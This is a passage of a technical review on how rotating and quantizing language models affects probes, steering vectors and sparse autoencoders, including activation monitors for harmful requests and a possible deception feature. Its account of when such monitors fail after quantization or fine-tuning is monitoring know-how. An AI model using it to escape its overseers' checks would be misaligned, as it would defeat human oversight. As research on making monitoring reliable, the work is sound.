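The error is far worse in a real model. After a random rotation, the cosine similarity between the intended direction and the actual one typically has a magnitude of about 1/√d. With d = 4,096 coordinates, that is 1/64, which puts the two directions about 1 degree from perpendicular. A steering vector of length 10 then moves the activation about 0.16 along the intended direction, as often backward as forward, and nearly 10 at right angles to it. Raising α doesn't help, because the unintended part grows at the same rate.

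A copied probe fails for the same reason, since it reads a direction nearly perpendicular to the one it was trained on. A researcher who doesn't know about the rotation could wrongly conclude that quantization had destroyed the feature.

### What depends on the coordinates

| Stays the same | Reason |
|---|---|
| Dot products and cosine similarities between activations | Q preserves them |
| The length of each token's vector | Q preserves it |
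| The variance of each principal component | The covariance matrix C becomes QCQᵀ, which has the same eigenvalues |
| Attention patterns, including sinks | The query and key matrices cancel the rotation when they read the stream |

| Changes | Reason |
|---|---|
| Which residual coordinates are largest | Every new coordinate mixes old ones |
| Kurtosis | A random rotation brings it down to about 3 |
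| Activations standardized coordinate by coordinate | The new coordinates have different averages and spreads |
| Probes trained with an L1 penalty | The penalty depends on the axes |
| Steering restricted to chosen coordinates | The choice refers to the old axes |

These two tables suggest a simple test for a hidden rotation. If the first token's vector is hundreds of times longer than the others but no coordinate stands out, someone has probably rotated the model.

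Most methods in the second table still convert if the tool already exists. The trouble comes from repeating the training recipe in the rotated model. A ridge probe is safe either way, because its penalty is on the squared length of the weights, which a rotation preserves. Retraining it on rotated activations gives

(Q XᵀX Qᵀ + λI)⁻¹ Q XᵀY = Q (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ XᵀY

which is the old probe multiplied by Q.

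An L1 penalty is proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute values, so it favors probes that use few coordinates. H₄ turns the weights (1, 0, 0, 0) into (½, ½, ½, ½), which raises the sum from 1 to 2. With 4,096 coordinates, a Hadamard rotation raises it from 1 to 64. The converted probe still gives the same scores, but retraining with the penalty would generally produce a different probe.

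In coordinate-wise steering, the coordinates must be selected before the vector is rotated. Roh and colleagues added a steering vector v only at the coordinates selected by a mask m, which gives m ⊙ v. The correct conversion is Q(m ⊙ v). Applying the old mask to the rotated vector, m ⊙ (Qv), keeps an arbitrary part of it. Similarly, if a probe was trained on standardized activations, the averages and scales should be folded into its weights and bias before the ordinary rule is applied.

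### Rotations that keep coordinates intact

A rotation such as QuaRot's mixes every coordinate with every other, but a signed permutation only reorders the coordinates and flips the signs of some. Coordinate 17 in one copy of a model might then be minus coordinate 203 in another. Sweeney (2026), in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, proved that signed permutations are generally the only exact rotations as long as a model keeps its RMSNorm gains.

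Let G be the diagonal matrix of gains. For the rotated model to do the same job with gains of its own, QGQᵀ must also be diagonal. Take gains of 0.5 and 2. Swapping the two coordinates swaps the gains, and flipping a sign changes nothing. But mixing the coordinates with H₂ gives

QGQᵀ = [1.25, −0.75; −0.75, 1.25]

and no set of per-coordinate gains can reproduce the entries off the diagonal. Folding the gains into the weights replaces G with the identity matrix. QQᵀ is always the identity, so every rotation becomes possible.

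As the one exception to the theorem, coordinates can mix if they have identical gains in every normalization layer. Sweeney checked the stored gains of five models and found up to 345 coordinates sharing a value within one layer, but no two coordinates that matched in all layers. LayerNorm is stricter than RMSNorm. It subtracts the average, which changes when individual signs are flipped, so it allows only permutations and a flip of all signs at once.

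Sweeney also tested the conversion rules on TinyLlama-1.1B, a small open model with 2,048 coordinates, using steering vectors for sentiment, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and refusal. After a random signed permutation, the converted vectors had almost exactly the same effect as the originals, with an average error below 0.00003. But of their ten largest coordinates, the original and converted vectors shared an average of only 0.05 for sentiment and 0 for the other two. Two random sets of ten coordinates would also share 0.05 on average.

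Four audits of published methods gave the same result:

- **Knowledge neurons**, which are MLP neurons in BERT that researchers link to particular facts. Sweeney permuted the neurons here instead of the residual stream.
- **The refusal direction** in Llama-2-7B-chat.
- **A sycophancy steering vector** in TinyLlama.
- **Attribution scores** in four models, which rank coordinates by activation times gradient.

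The relabeling changed each model's behavior by no more than 0.00004, but none of the highlighted coordinates or neurons kept its index. For refusal and attribution, mapping the indices back recovered all ten.

These results follow from the algebra, so the experiments mainly confirm that the conversion code is correct. The results also show that a list of important coordinates is specific to a particular copy of a model, although it mostly still applies to fine-tuned copies. Sweeney found that 96.2 to 100% of coordinates kept their positions after fine-tuning in several model families.

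Signs are easy to overlook. Sweeney fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B to classify movie reviews by training an adapter, a small set of changes added to the weights, then moved the adapter to a relabeled copy of the model. Accuracy was 94.4% when both the order and the signs were matched, compared with 94.5% originally, but fell to 52.3% when only the order was matched, about the same as without the adapter.

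After a dense rotation, renumbering can't recover a list of coordinates. An experiment that zeroes a coordinate is still possible, but only as an operation on a direction. For example, zeroing coordinate 1415 in LLaMA2-7B corresponds to ablating the direction given by column 1415 of the rotation matrix Q in the rotated copy. If Q is a Hadamard matrix, every entry of that column is 1/64 or −1/64.

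### Activations read inside a layer

The rules above apply to the residual stream before normalization. Many tools instead read the normalized vector that enters a layer, which in the original model is G N(x). In the rotated model, with the gains folded into the weights, the layer receives Q N(x). Folding stretches and shrinks coordinates, so it changes lengths and angles, and the tools must correct for it:

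- a probe w becomes Q G w
- a steering vector v becomes Q G⁻¹ v

In the worked example from the previous section, the normalized vector was (1.4, 0.2) and the gains were 0.5 and 2, so the original layer received (0.7, 0.4). A probe with weights (1, 1) gives a score of 1.1 on that input. The rotated layer receives (1, 1) instead. Multiplying the probe's weights by the gains and then rotating them gives (1.9, −0.8), and the score is still 1.1. Rotating the weights without first multiplying by the gains gives (1.4, 0.2), and the score changes to 1.6.

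An SAE trained on these inputs needs the same corrections. Its encoder becomes W_E G Qᵀ, and its reconstruction must be multiplied by Q G⁻¹ before the layer uses it. If a gain is zero, G⁻¹ doesn't exist, and a steering vector with a nonzero entry in that coordinate has no equivalent at this point in the rotated model.

Rotating the residual stream leaves the values of MLP neurons unchanged. QuaRot mixes these values only because it also multiplies them by a Hadamard matrix H just before the down-projection. Code that records the down-projection's input, a common way to collect neuron activations, will therefore record Ha instead of the activations a. Multiplying by Hᵀ recovers a. A tool that adds a vector to this input must first multiply that vector by H.

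The neurons keep their own axes because of the nonlinearity. In *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022) worked out which invertible matrices can be moved from one side of a nonlinearity to the other. For ReLU, these are only the matrices that reorder the neurons and multiply each by a positive number. Sweeney notes that the gated MLPs in LLaMA-style models also allow sign flips, because one branch doesn't pass through the nonlinearity. A neuron's sign in these models is therefore arbitrary, as is its index.

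Godfrey and colleagues also tested whether this affects interpretability. In ResNet-50, an image classifier, rotating the activations reduced the number of units that matched human concepts. It didn't reduce the number in two networks without a nonlinearity at the point they examined. These results come from image models, but they suggest that single coordinates are easier to interpret where the architecture treats them separately. Transformers don't do this in the residual stream.

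Attention heads fall between these cases. QuaRot rotates each head's value vectors, so a tool that reads them needs that head's rotation. *GaugeQuant* (2026) points out that query heads sharing one set of keys and values must also share this rotation. Queries and keys are more restricted, because a rotation commutes with rotary position embeddings only if it turns each pair of coordinates within its own plane, which leaves too little freedom to remove outliers. QuaRot therefore rotates queries and keys only after the position embeddings, so a tool that reads them before that step needs no conversion.

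### Retraining an SAE in the rotated model

An existing SAE can be converted exactly, but training a new one on rotated activations might produce a different dictionary. An SAE and its converted version have the same code and reconstruction error, so every solution in the original model has an equally good counterpart in the rotated one. Any difference would therefore come from something other than the training objective.

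The difference comes from Adam, whose steps depend on the axes. A signed permutation only reorders Adam's running averages of squared gradients. Sweeney shows that converting them exactly after a dense rotation would also require the products of different weights' gradients, which Adam doesn't store. This matters in practice because of outliers. In the original model, only the weights attached to an outlier coordinate receive its large gradients, so Adam can scale down their steps separately. In the rotated model, every coordinate carries part of the outlier, so Adam can no longer scale down the outlier's steps separately from the rest.

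How much this changes the learned features is an open question, since Sweeney's argument is purely algebraic. SAEs trained on the same activations from different random seeds already learn partly different features, so a fair experiment would need to use that variation as a baseline. The rotation matters only if dictionaries from the original and rotated models differ more than dictionaries trained on the same activations from different seeds.

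### Recovering an unknown rotation

If a developer releases a rotated model without the rotation, anyone who also has the original can recover it from matching activations:

1. Run the same text through both models and record the residual stream before normalization, at the same layer. This gives pairs of vectors, xᵢ from the original and yᵢ from the rotated model. If the original uses LayerNorm, subtract each xᵢ's average entry first.
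2. Divide every vector by its length so that massive activations don't dominate the fit.
3. Compute M = y₁x₁ᵀ + y₂x₂ᵀ + … and its singular value decomposition, M = UΣVᵀ.
4. Set Q = UVᵀ.
5. Check on new text that Qxᵢ matches yᵢ. The same Q should also work at every other layer, because all layers share one stream.

Step 4 is the standard solution to the orthogonal Procrustes problem, which is to find the rotation Q that minimizes the total squared distance between Qxᵢ and yᵢ. The text must supply at least as many independent vectors as there are coordinates, or part of Q will be arbitrary. Repeating the fit with shuffled pairs shows how good a match can look by chance. If the model's weights are available, it is easier to fit Q to the embedding table, which requires no text, because each rotated embedding is Q times the original.

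A signed permutation takes much less data to recover. Sweeney recovered one in TinyLlama from 22 tokens by matching the coordinates with the largest absolute correlation and then reading off the signs. Matching by the highest signed correlation fails when a coordinate's sign is flipped, because its correlation with its true partner is then the most negative. In three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, that method found only about half of the partners, while matching by absolute correlation found all of them.

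### Do separately trained models differ by a random rotation?

Two models trained from different random seeds aren't rotated copies of each other, but McCann (2026) argues in *Polymorphism Is Rotation* that their residual streams differ by a uniformly random rotation.

McCann trained an SAE on one copy of Pythia-70m, whose activations have 512 coordinates, and applied it to copies trained from other seeds. Explained variance (1 for perfect reconstruction, 0 for always guessing the average) was negative from layer 2 on. Fitting one rotation for each pair of models at each point in the network raised it to between 0.85 and 0.99. Small two-layer models trained to check brackets behaved similarly.

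But high explained variance is weak evidence that the features match. When McCann fed the bracket models' SAEs random noise with the same means and covariances as real activations, explained variance was still 0.94 to 0.98 at most points inside the network. A rotation could therefore restore reconstruction by lining up only the directions of greatest variance. A stricter test is whether each dictionary entry is active on the same tokens in both models. In Pythia, the rotation raised the average correlation on this test from at most 0.08 to between 0.25 and 0.44, so it accounts for only part of the difference between the models.

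The tests of randomness also vary in strength. For a rotation R, McCann measured its distance from the identity matrix I,

‖R − I‖ = √(2d − 2 · trace(R))

and found 31.99 on average, compared with 32.00 expected for a random rotation. The eigenvalues of R also looked random. But neither the trace nor the eigenvalues depend on the choice of axes, so neither can show whether R sends coordinates to coordinates. A random permutation, which leaves about one coordinate in place, has a distance of about 31.97 and would very probably pass the eigenvalue test too.

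McCann's third test is more informative. The permutation closest to R was 29.6 away, about the distance expected by chance. If R were a signed permutation with half of its signs flipped, the distance would be at most about 22.6. So most coordinates of one model have no single partner in the other. But the test averages over all 512 coordinates, so three perfect matches would lower the distance only to about 29.5.

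A privileged basis should show up in those few coordinates. If both models have outliers on single coordinates, as larger Pythia models do, a rotation that matches their activations must map one model's outlier coordinates close to the other's. A uniformly random rotation would spread them over every coordinate.

Another of McCann's results is hard to reconcile with a random rotation. Before any rotation, the best matches between dictionary entries from separately trained models had an average cosine similarity of 0.91 to 0.93. If R were random, the best match among 4,096 entries would have a similarity of about 0.16. McCann attributes the SAE's failure to the encoder alone, but a random rotation would move the decoder's directions just as much. Something else must make the dictionaries look alike, perhaps a few dominant directions that many entries share.

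*Off-Axis, On Purpose* (Oskin, 2026) provides more evidence that most of the basis is arbitrary. After aligning two GPT-2-sized models by the way they read out predictions, Oskin found that the directions they used for concepts were 89.7 degrees apart on average, compared with 91.4 for random orientations. Models also trained equally well with any of 13 fixed rotations built in, and could adopt a randomly chosen basis with a small increase in perplexity. Oskin cautions that angles near 90 degrees are easy to overinterpret in high dimensions. The average also reveals little about a few special coordinates.

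Sweeney matched individual coordinates between models. Between the separately trained Qwen2-0.5B and Qwen2.5-0.5B, 28 of 896 coordinates kept the same partner and sign on general text, mathematics and code, as did about 1.0% and 0.5% of coordinates in two other comparisons. To check that the matches were real, Sweeney pushed each coordinate and its partner by eight standard deviations and compared the effects on the models' outputs. For the ten pairs with opposite signs in the 0.5B models, the correlation was 0.185 with the fitted sign, −0.010 without it and 0.022 for random coordinates. The correlation is modest, but it is hard to explain if the bases are completely unrelated.

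A single rotation also worked much less well there. For the 1.5-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2 and Qwen2.5, the best rotation explained only 15% of the variance in standardized activations, while an unrestricted linear map explained 47%. These models differ in more than their random seed, so some mismatch is expected. Standardizing also stops a few large coordinates from dominating the score, which may partly explain why McCann's numbers are higher.

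Fitting a rotation can increase the error when one model is derived from the other. Sweeney moved an SAE from Qwen2.5-1.5B to its mathematics version. The reconstruction error was 0.67 with the SAE copied unchanged and 1.12 with a fitted rotation, where 1 is no better than guessing the average. Related models already share most of their coordinates, so the fitted rotation had little to correct and added error.

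McCann's claim therefore seems right for most of the space but not for every coordinate. It is compatible with a privileged basis if training puts a few outliers on coordinates that vary with the random seed and leaves most features in directions unrelated to the axes.

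## Does rotating before rounding protect feature directions?

Rotation alone leaves every feature intact, so any damage to features in a rotated 4-bit model comes from rounding. Rotating first usually reduces that damage because it makes the quantization step smaller. The exceptions are tokens with massive activations and number formats that already give each small group of coordinates its own scale.

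No published experiment seems to compare probes, steering vectors or SAEs on rotated and unrotated models at the same bit-width, so the answer still has to be inferred from arithmetic and from experiments on what models can do.

### How rounding error reaches a feature

Let ε be the rounding error in an activation h, so that the rounded vector is h + ε. A tool that reads the unit direction u then gets

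u · (h + ε) = u · h + u · ε

With step s, each entry of ε lies between −s/2 and s/2. If every value in that range is equally likely, the entry's variance is s²/12. If the errors are also independent of each other, the variance of the feature's error is

(u₁² + … + u_d²) · s²/12 = s²/12

because the squares of a unit vector's entries sum to 1. The typical error is thus about 0.29 steps in every direction. A rotation turns u into Qu, which also has length one, so the formula still holds and only s changes.

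At 4 bits, s is the largest entry divided by 7. Let c be the crest factor, which is the largest entry divided by the vector's root mean square. The error variance, as a share of the average squared entry, is then

c² / (12 × 7²) = c² / 588

Sathyanarayanan and Xu (2026), in *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove*, examined the inputs to the weight matrices of five Llama, Qwen3 and Gemma models. Average crest factors ranged from 7.5 to 47 before rotation and from 3.5 to 3.9 after a full Hadamard rotation. The formula predicts an error of 2.1 to 2.6% for the rotated inputs, and they measured the same range.

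An incomplete rotation helps less than a full one. QuaRot's code has no Hadamard matrix for one layer width in Qwen3-4B, so Sathyanarayanan and Xu first rotated the input of that width in 19 separate blocks. The rotated input had a crest factor of 7.0 and an error of 8.0%. A full-width matrix lowered these to 3.85 and 2.5%, and roughly halved the 4-bit model's accuracy loss on trivia questions. Ten of the 42 popular models they checked have at least one width for which QuaRot's code has no matrix.

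### One outlier among 4,096 coordinates

The table gives typical values for a vector with one coordinate of 100 and 4,095 others with a standard deviation of 1. It also gives them for an outlier of 7,000, about the size of the largest in Mixtral-8x7B.

| | No rotation | Random orthogonal matrix | Hadamard matrix with random signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest entry, outlier of 100 | 100 | 7.1 | 5.2 |
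| Step at 4 bits | 14.3 | 1.0 | 0.74 |
| Largest entry, outlier of 7,000 | 7,000 | 418 | 113 |
| Step at 4 bits | 1,000 | 60 | 16 |

Without rotation, an outlier of 100 makes every value below 7.1 round to zero, including all the ordinary coordinates. The noise formula doesn't apply to them because each of their rounding errors is exactly the negative of the original value. Any feature that doesn't involve the outlier coordinate therefore has a reading of zero on every text.

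The Hadamard matrix spreads the outlier across all coordinates, adding 100/64 ≈ 1.6 to some and subtracting it from the others. The ordinary values still contribute a standard deviation of 1, and the largest of 4,096 such contributions is usually about 3.6. The largest entry is therefore about 5.2, which gives a rounding step of about 0.74 and an error variance of 0.74²/12 ≈ 0.046. For a feature whose reading has a variance of 1, the added noise is 4 to 5% of that variance, which would be small enough for most probes to still work.

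### Why massive activations still cause trouble

With an outlier of 7,000, the Hadamard matrix puts every coordinate within about 4 of 109 or −109. The two highest rounding levels are 113 and 97, so almost every coordinate rounds to 113 or −113. Rounding therefore erases the small differences that held the features, just as it did without rotation.

*SignRot* (Gim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) shows that two separate clusters form roughly when the outlier's square exceeds the sum of all the other squares. For one token in layer 2 of LLaMA2-7B, the threshold was about 58 and the outlier was 1,510. Like LightRot, the method makes the outlier shift all coordinates in the same direction, then moves the levels with a zero-point. In the example, the 16 levels would then only have to cover about 106 to 113, in steps of about 0.5, and the features would survive. But the method aligns only one outlier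 coordinate, so a second large one would still split the values.

Xiang and Zhang (2024), in *DFRot*, measured the 4-bit error of individual tokens in four LLaMA models. On most tokens, random orthogonal and Hadamard matrices reduced the error by similar amounts. On tokens with massive activations, Hadamard matrices reduced it only slightly and random orthogonal matrices greatly increased it. Keeping just those tokens in 16-bit precision removed the difference in perplexity between the two kinds of rotation:

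| Model | Orthogonal | Hadamard | Orthogonal, massive tokens at 16 bits | Hadamard, massive tokens at 16 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 7.71 | 6.20 | 6.10 | 6.10 |
| LLaMA3-8B | 10.15 | 8.02 | 7.68 | 7.67 |

Rotation can increase the error, as in the example with 7,000. Without rotation, the outlier is stored exactly and the total squared error is about 4,095, the sum of the squares of the deleted values. With a random orthogonal matrix, the step of 60 gives a total of about 1.2 million. Each feature's reading then has noise with a standard deviation of 17, compared with 1 for the real reading. A probe or SAE would give high readings for features that aren't there.

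Losing the features of these tokens probably matters little, since their vectors barely change from text to text. The higher perplexity more likely comes from the tokens' role as attention sinks, because errors in a sink's key and value affect every token that attends to it.

*PrefixQuant* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) avoids the problem by confining massive activations to a few fixed tokens. For LLaMA2-7B, it places a period, a newline and the start marker before every text. It computes these tokens' keys and values once, in full precision, and stores them in the KV cache. The text's own tokens then no longer develop massive activations.

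Before this change, two of 2,048 tokens caused 94.7% of the 4-bit error in layer 2's output. The table shows how the change affected that error and the input to the layer's down-projection.

| Method | Largest token peak relative to the median token's | Error |
|---|---|---|
| No rotation | 4,161 | 54.63 |
| Hadamard rotation | 461 | 7.88 |
| Hadamard rotation and prefixed tokens | 2.4 | 0.04 |

Czakó, Kertész and Szénási (2025), in *Turning LLM Activations Quantization-Friendly*, found the opposite effect of rotation in the same down-projection: the error was higher with a Hadamard matrix than without one. They didn't clip large values, rounded the weights too, and measured the error right after the down-projection. So whether rotation helps a massive token at all depends on the details of the quantizer. They also showed that several outliers on one token can add up. If the outliers are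 o₁, o₂ and so on, the largest rotated entry is about

(|o₁| + |o₂| + …) / √d

plus a small contribution from the ordinary coordinates.

### When only the weights are rounded

A weight-only scheme rounds no activations, so the step that matters is that of the weights. Let e be the rounding error in one row of a weight matrix, with step s_w. The error in that row's output is e · h, and if the individual errors are independent, its variance is

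‖h‖² · s_w² / 12

A rotation preserves ‖h‖, so a large activation magnifies weight errors as much after rotation as before. Rotation can help only by making the largest weights smaller relative to the others, which reduces s_w.

Weights have milder outliers than activations, so there is less to gain. Ashkboos and colleagues tested this on LLaMA2 with 4-bit weights and 16-bit activations:

| Model | Perplexity at 16 bits | Plain rounding | Plain rounding after rotation | GPTQ | GPTQ after rotation |
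|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 5.47 | 6.99 | 6.76 | 8.25 | 5.60 |
| 13B | 4.88 | 6.32 | 5.48 | 5.65 | 5.00 |
| 70B | 3.32 | 4.45 | 3.66 | 3.87 | 3.41 |

Rotation helps more at lower precision. With 3-bit weights and plain rounding, it lowered the 70B model's perplexity from 42.11 to 5.25. The formula doesn't cover GPTQ, which makes later errors in a row offset earlier ones.

According to *Dissecting Quantization Error* (2026), a layer's relative error depends partly on alignment, meaning how well the directions in which activations are large match those in which the weights are large. No rotation can change this alignment, because rotation turns the activations and weights together.

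### The closest thing to a direct test

Sathyanarayanan and Xu rounded the residual stream at a single layer and measured how much of its accuracy the model kept on induction and retrieval. Induction means repeating the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token in a random sequence. Retrieval means recalling the value paired with a given key. The table shows the median share of the original accuracy that remained across four model families.

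| Change to the residual stream | Induction | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| 4-bit rounding | 0.681 | 0.272 |
| 3-bit rounding | 0.001 | 0.000 |
| Random noise as large as the 3-bit error | 0.681 | 0.219 |
| 3-bit rounding after rotation | 0.980 | 0.694 |

At 3 bits, the rotated model kept nearly all of its induction ability, while the unrotated one lost it. In the noise row, random noise as large as the rounding error did far less damage, so the size of the error doesn't fully explain the loss. Without rotation, rounding turns many small values into zeros. In the inputs to the down-projection, rounding to 4 bits zeroed 93 to 98% of values, which accounted for 19 to 31% of the squared length. After a full rotation, it zeroed about 20% of values, which accounted for only 0.5%.

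The features that these abilities depend on must have survived well enough for the model to use them. That is encouraging for probes and SAEs, but a model can keep an ability even if a particular feature becomes unreadable, especially a feature the task doesn't need.

Like the derivation, this experiment covers rounding at only one point in the model. QuaRot rounds the input to every layer and keeps the residual stream in 16-bit precision. The input to a probe on the stream therefore contains the errors of all earlier layers, after the weights and nonlinearities have changed them. If 64 layers each added an error of the same size, the total would be 8 times one layer's error if the errors were independent, and 64 times if they all pointed the same way.

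Rounding every layer's input to 4 bits raised Llama-3.2-3B's perplexity from 7.46 to 142 without rotation, but only to 8.42 with it. Rotation therefore kept the errors from accumulating disastrously.

The assumption of independent errors holds fairly well after rotation. Random noise of the same size did 81 to 121% as much damage to induction as the real error did. For retrieval, it did only about 60% as much in Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-2-2B, so the real error there still has some harmful structure. The normal distribution in the worked example is also a simplification. *Pushing the Limits of Block Rotations in Post-Training Quantization* (2026) reports that magnitude is concentrated markedly differently in real activations than common distributions imply.

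To test this directly, researchers could round a model and its rotated copy to the same bit-width, convert their tools to the rotated coordinates, and compare each tool's readings with those from the 16-bit model. They would need to report massive-activation tokens separately, because those could dominate the average.

### Can rotation harm features that plain rounding would spare?

Rotation spreads the rounding error evenly, so it can add noise where there was none. In the example with an outlier of 100, plain rounding sets every ordinary feature to zero, including features absent from the text. After rotation, an absent feature reads about 0.2 above or below zero. A probe with a low threshold could then produce false positives, and an SAE could activate entries that should be inactive. A feature that normally reads only about 0.1 would be hard to distinguish from the noise, although plain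 rounding would have set it to zero anyway.

Rounding without rotation can spare features when each small group of coordinates has its own scale, because rotating across groups would spread an outlier's harm from one group to all of them. *FLAMIA* (2026) reports this for attention computed in 4-bit floating point, with outliers in the keys. Rotation lowered the cosine similarity with the exact output from 0.937 to 0.857 in NVFP4, but raised it from 0.749 to 0.816 in the coarser MXFP4.

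Damage to weak features might show up in rarely used knowledge. Sathyanarayanan and Xu tested four models on 2,000 trivia questions before and after 4-bit rounding with rotation. The rounded models lost 43 to 51% of the correct answers that no other model had given, but only 6 to 9% of those that all four had given.

Rotation doesn't seem to be why models lose rare facts first, since unrotated models did too. In Qwen3-1.7B, an unrotated 6-bit version lost 23 percentage points of accuracy on one set of questions, while a rotated 4-bit version with slightly lower perplexity lost 12. In the other three models, rotated and unrotated versions with similar perplexity did about equally well or differed as their perplexity would predict.

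### What learned rotations protect

If the noise formula held exactly, every direction would get the same error, and a learned rotation could help only by shrinking the step, which would benefit all features. Real errors are less uniform, so a method such as SpinQuant, which adjusts the rotation to improve next-word prediction, could also move error from directions that matter for prediction to directions that don't.

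Sathyanarayanan and Xu found some evidence of such a trade-off using their own version of the method. In Qwen3-4B, the learned rotation lowered perplexity from 10.29 to 9.73 but also lowered retrieval accuracy by 6.2 percentage points. Accuracy on trivia questions rose by 2.6 points, so the rotation didn't hurt every task. The trade-off was smaller in Qwen3-1.7B and reversed when they turned off the clipping of large values.

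Other methods choose the rotation by its effect on the activations themselves. Xiang and Zhang minimize the squared rounding error, giving extra weight to tokens with massive activations. This lowered LLaMA3-70B's perplexity from 5.92 with QuaRot to 4.97. *ConQuR* (2026) rotates activations toward vectors whose entries all have the same magnitude. In every layer of three models, its rotations gave a lower error than Hadamard matrices, SpinQuant or DFRot.

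These objectives don't favor directions that help predict the next word, so they may be safer for features that have little effect on that prediction. A deception feature could be one of these, because SpinQuant's sample text may contain few examples of deception. If the feature barely affects the loss on that text, training won't favor rotations that preserve it, and perplexity could stay low even if the feature were damaged.

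## Do probes and steering vectors still work on quantized models?

To use a probe or steering vector on a quantized model, researchers can either transfer it unchanged from the full-precision model or extract a new one from the quantized model's activations. Extracting a new one works as long as the quantized model still represents the relevant property along some direction. Transfer works only if that direction is nearly the same as in the full-precision model.

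Most experiments use two formats from the bitsandbytes library. INT8 is the LLM.int8() method of Dettmers and colleagues, which computes in 8 bits except on outlier coordinates. NF4 stores the weights in 4 bits, with levels spaced to suit normally distributed values, and leaves the activations in 16 bits.

None of these experiments rotates the model, so the probes and steering vectors don't need to be converted to new coordinates. The experiments also don't round activations to 4 bits, the setting where outliers do the most harm and rotation helps most, so the evidence is mainly about rounded weights.

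### Probes trained at full precision

*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) reports the most direct test of transfer. Duan trained linear probes on Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, then applied the frozen probes to altered copies of the same models. The four kinds of probe detected harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information, and requests that are actually unsafe rather than just unsafe-sounding. Each probe read the residual stream on the last token of the prompt at one of six layers, and Duan trained five probes per layer on different parts of the data.

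Duan evaluated the probes by AUC, the chance that a probe scores a random text with the property higher than a random text without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect probe gets 1.

| Change to the model | Cases | Median change in AUC | AUC fell by 0.05 or more | AUC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INT8 or NF4 | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| GPTQ or AWQ (weights only) | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
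| 8-bit weights and activations | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| Fine-tuning with an adapter | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| Fine-tuning an NF4 copy with an adapter | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Quantization alone caused a large drop in probe performance in only 16 of 840 cases, while fine-tuning did so in almost half. When Duan retrained the probes on the altered models, they recovered most of the lost performance, so the information was usually still there but had moved away from the direction the original probes used.

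The 840 cases are far from independent, since they cover two models and four properties, and the five probes for each layer share most of their training data. Duan tested GPTQ, AWQ and 8-bit activations only on Qwen. The contrast with fine-tuning is large enough to be credible despite these limits, but the 1.9% failure rate may not hold for other models.

AUC also measures only how a probe ranks texts, while a deployed monitor raises an alarm when the probe's score passes a fixed threshold. If quantization added the same amount to every score, AUC would stay the same but the number of alarms would change.

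Average accuracy can also stay the same while individual verdicts change, as long as equal numbers become right and wrong. Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, therefore compared verdicts text by text. Khatri moved sentiment and spam probes between 32-bit and 16-bit number formats and between batch sizes (the number of texts a model processes at once), which are much milder changes than low-bit quantization. On prompts, accuracy changed by at most 0.47 percentage points, and 0.076% of verdicts changed.

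Small rounding differences can also affect probes that read generated text, because they can make the model choose different words. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format, changing only the batch size made 25% of the generated texts differ by the twentieth token. Where the tokens differed, 12.9% of the probes' verdicts changed, compared with 0.12 to 0.15% where they matched. A 4-bit copy rounds far more coarsely and probably diverges more often, so a probe monitoring its output may give a different verdict because the text is different.

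Outliers caused a more drastic failure in Khatri's experiment. Activations in Gemma-3-4B exceeded the largest number that float16, the other common 16-bit format, can represent. Most of the recorded values were therefore undefined, leaving a probe with no usable input.

Two smaller results also suggest that 4-bit models keep readable information. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) measured how far apart classes of text lie in the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and found that the separation changed by at most 4.4% across 16-, 8- and 4-bit versions. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) reports that probes can separate truthful from hallucinated answers in NF4 copies of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. But those probes were trained on the NF4 copies, so the result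 doesn't show whether probes trained on the unquantized models would still work after quantization.

A probe can also avoid depending on the model's coordinates. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) describes each activation by its angles to the activations of a few hundred fixed example texts. Probes trained on these angles kept on average at least 85% of their above-chance AUC when moved to a completely different model, and they held up better than ordinary probes after model updates. Since rotation preserves angles, such a probe should also work on an exactly rotated copy of its model without conversion.

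### How activations can shift while concepts stay put

Quantization changes activations in a clearly detectable way even when probes keep working. In *Anosognosia in LLMs*, Izawa, Minegishi and Yamakata (2026) ran the same prompts through 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit versions of four models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, using GPTQ to round the weights. They then trained a linear classifier to identify which version had produced the last prompt token's activation.

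At the embedding layer, which GPTQ had left unrounded, accuracy at identifying the model's precision was 33%, the same as guessing. Right after the first quantized layer it was nearly 100%. It stayed there through the middle layers and was still above 80% in the final third. Using only the length of the activations gave at most about 60%, while using only their direction worked as well as using the full vectors. The generated text contained almost no information about the precision, with accuracy just below 40%.

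A short calculation shows why such a shift need not disturb concepts. Rounding replaces a weight matrix W with W + E, where the error E is the same for every text. Split a layer's input h into its average μ and its variation δ, as before. The error in the output is then

E h = E μ + E δ

The first term is a constant shift, and it can be large because much of an outlier's size usually belongs to μ. Now take two groups of texts, one with a property and one without, whose average inputs are μ + δ₁ and μ + δ₂. The difference between their average outputs is

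(W + E)(μ + δ₁) − (W + E)(μ + δ₂) = (W + E)(δ₁ − δ₂)

The constant shift cancels, so the steering vector changes only by E(δ₁ − δ₂). This is exact for a single matrix, but nonlinearities in later layers make the shift depend somewhat on the text.

Quantization can shift activations enough for a classifier to detect easily while barely changing a concept probe's scores. Suppose each of 4,096 coordinates varies between texts with a standard deviation of 1, so that a typical activation has length 64, and quantization moves every activation by 6.4 in the same direction. A classifier that measures activations along that direction can tell quantized from original ones with about 99.9% accuracy, because the two groups are 6.4 standard deviations apart. But the shift's component along an unrelated concept direction is typically only 6.4/64 = 0.1, so the scores of a probe for that concept barely change.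 *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) makes the general point that movement at right angles to a probe's weights leaves the probe's score unchanged.

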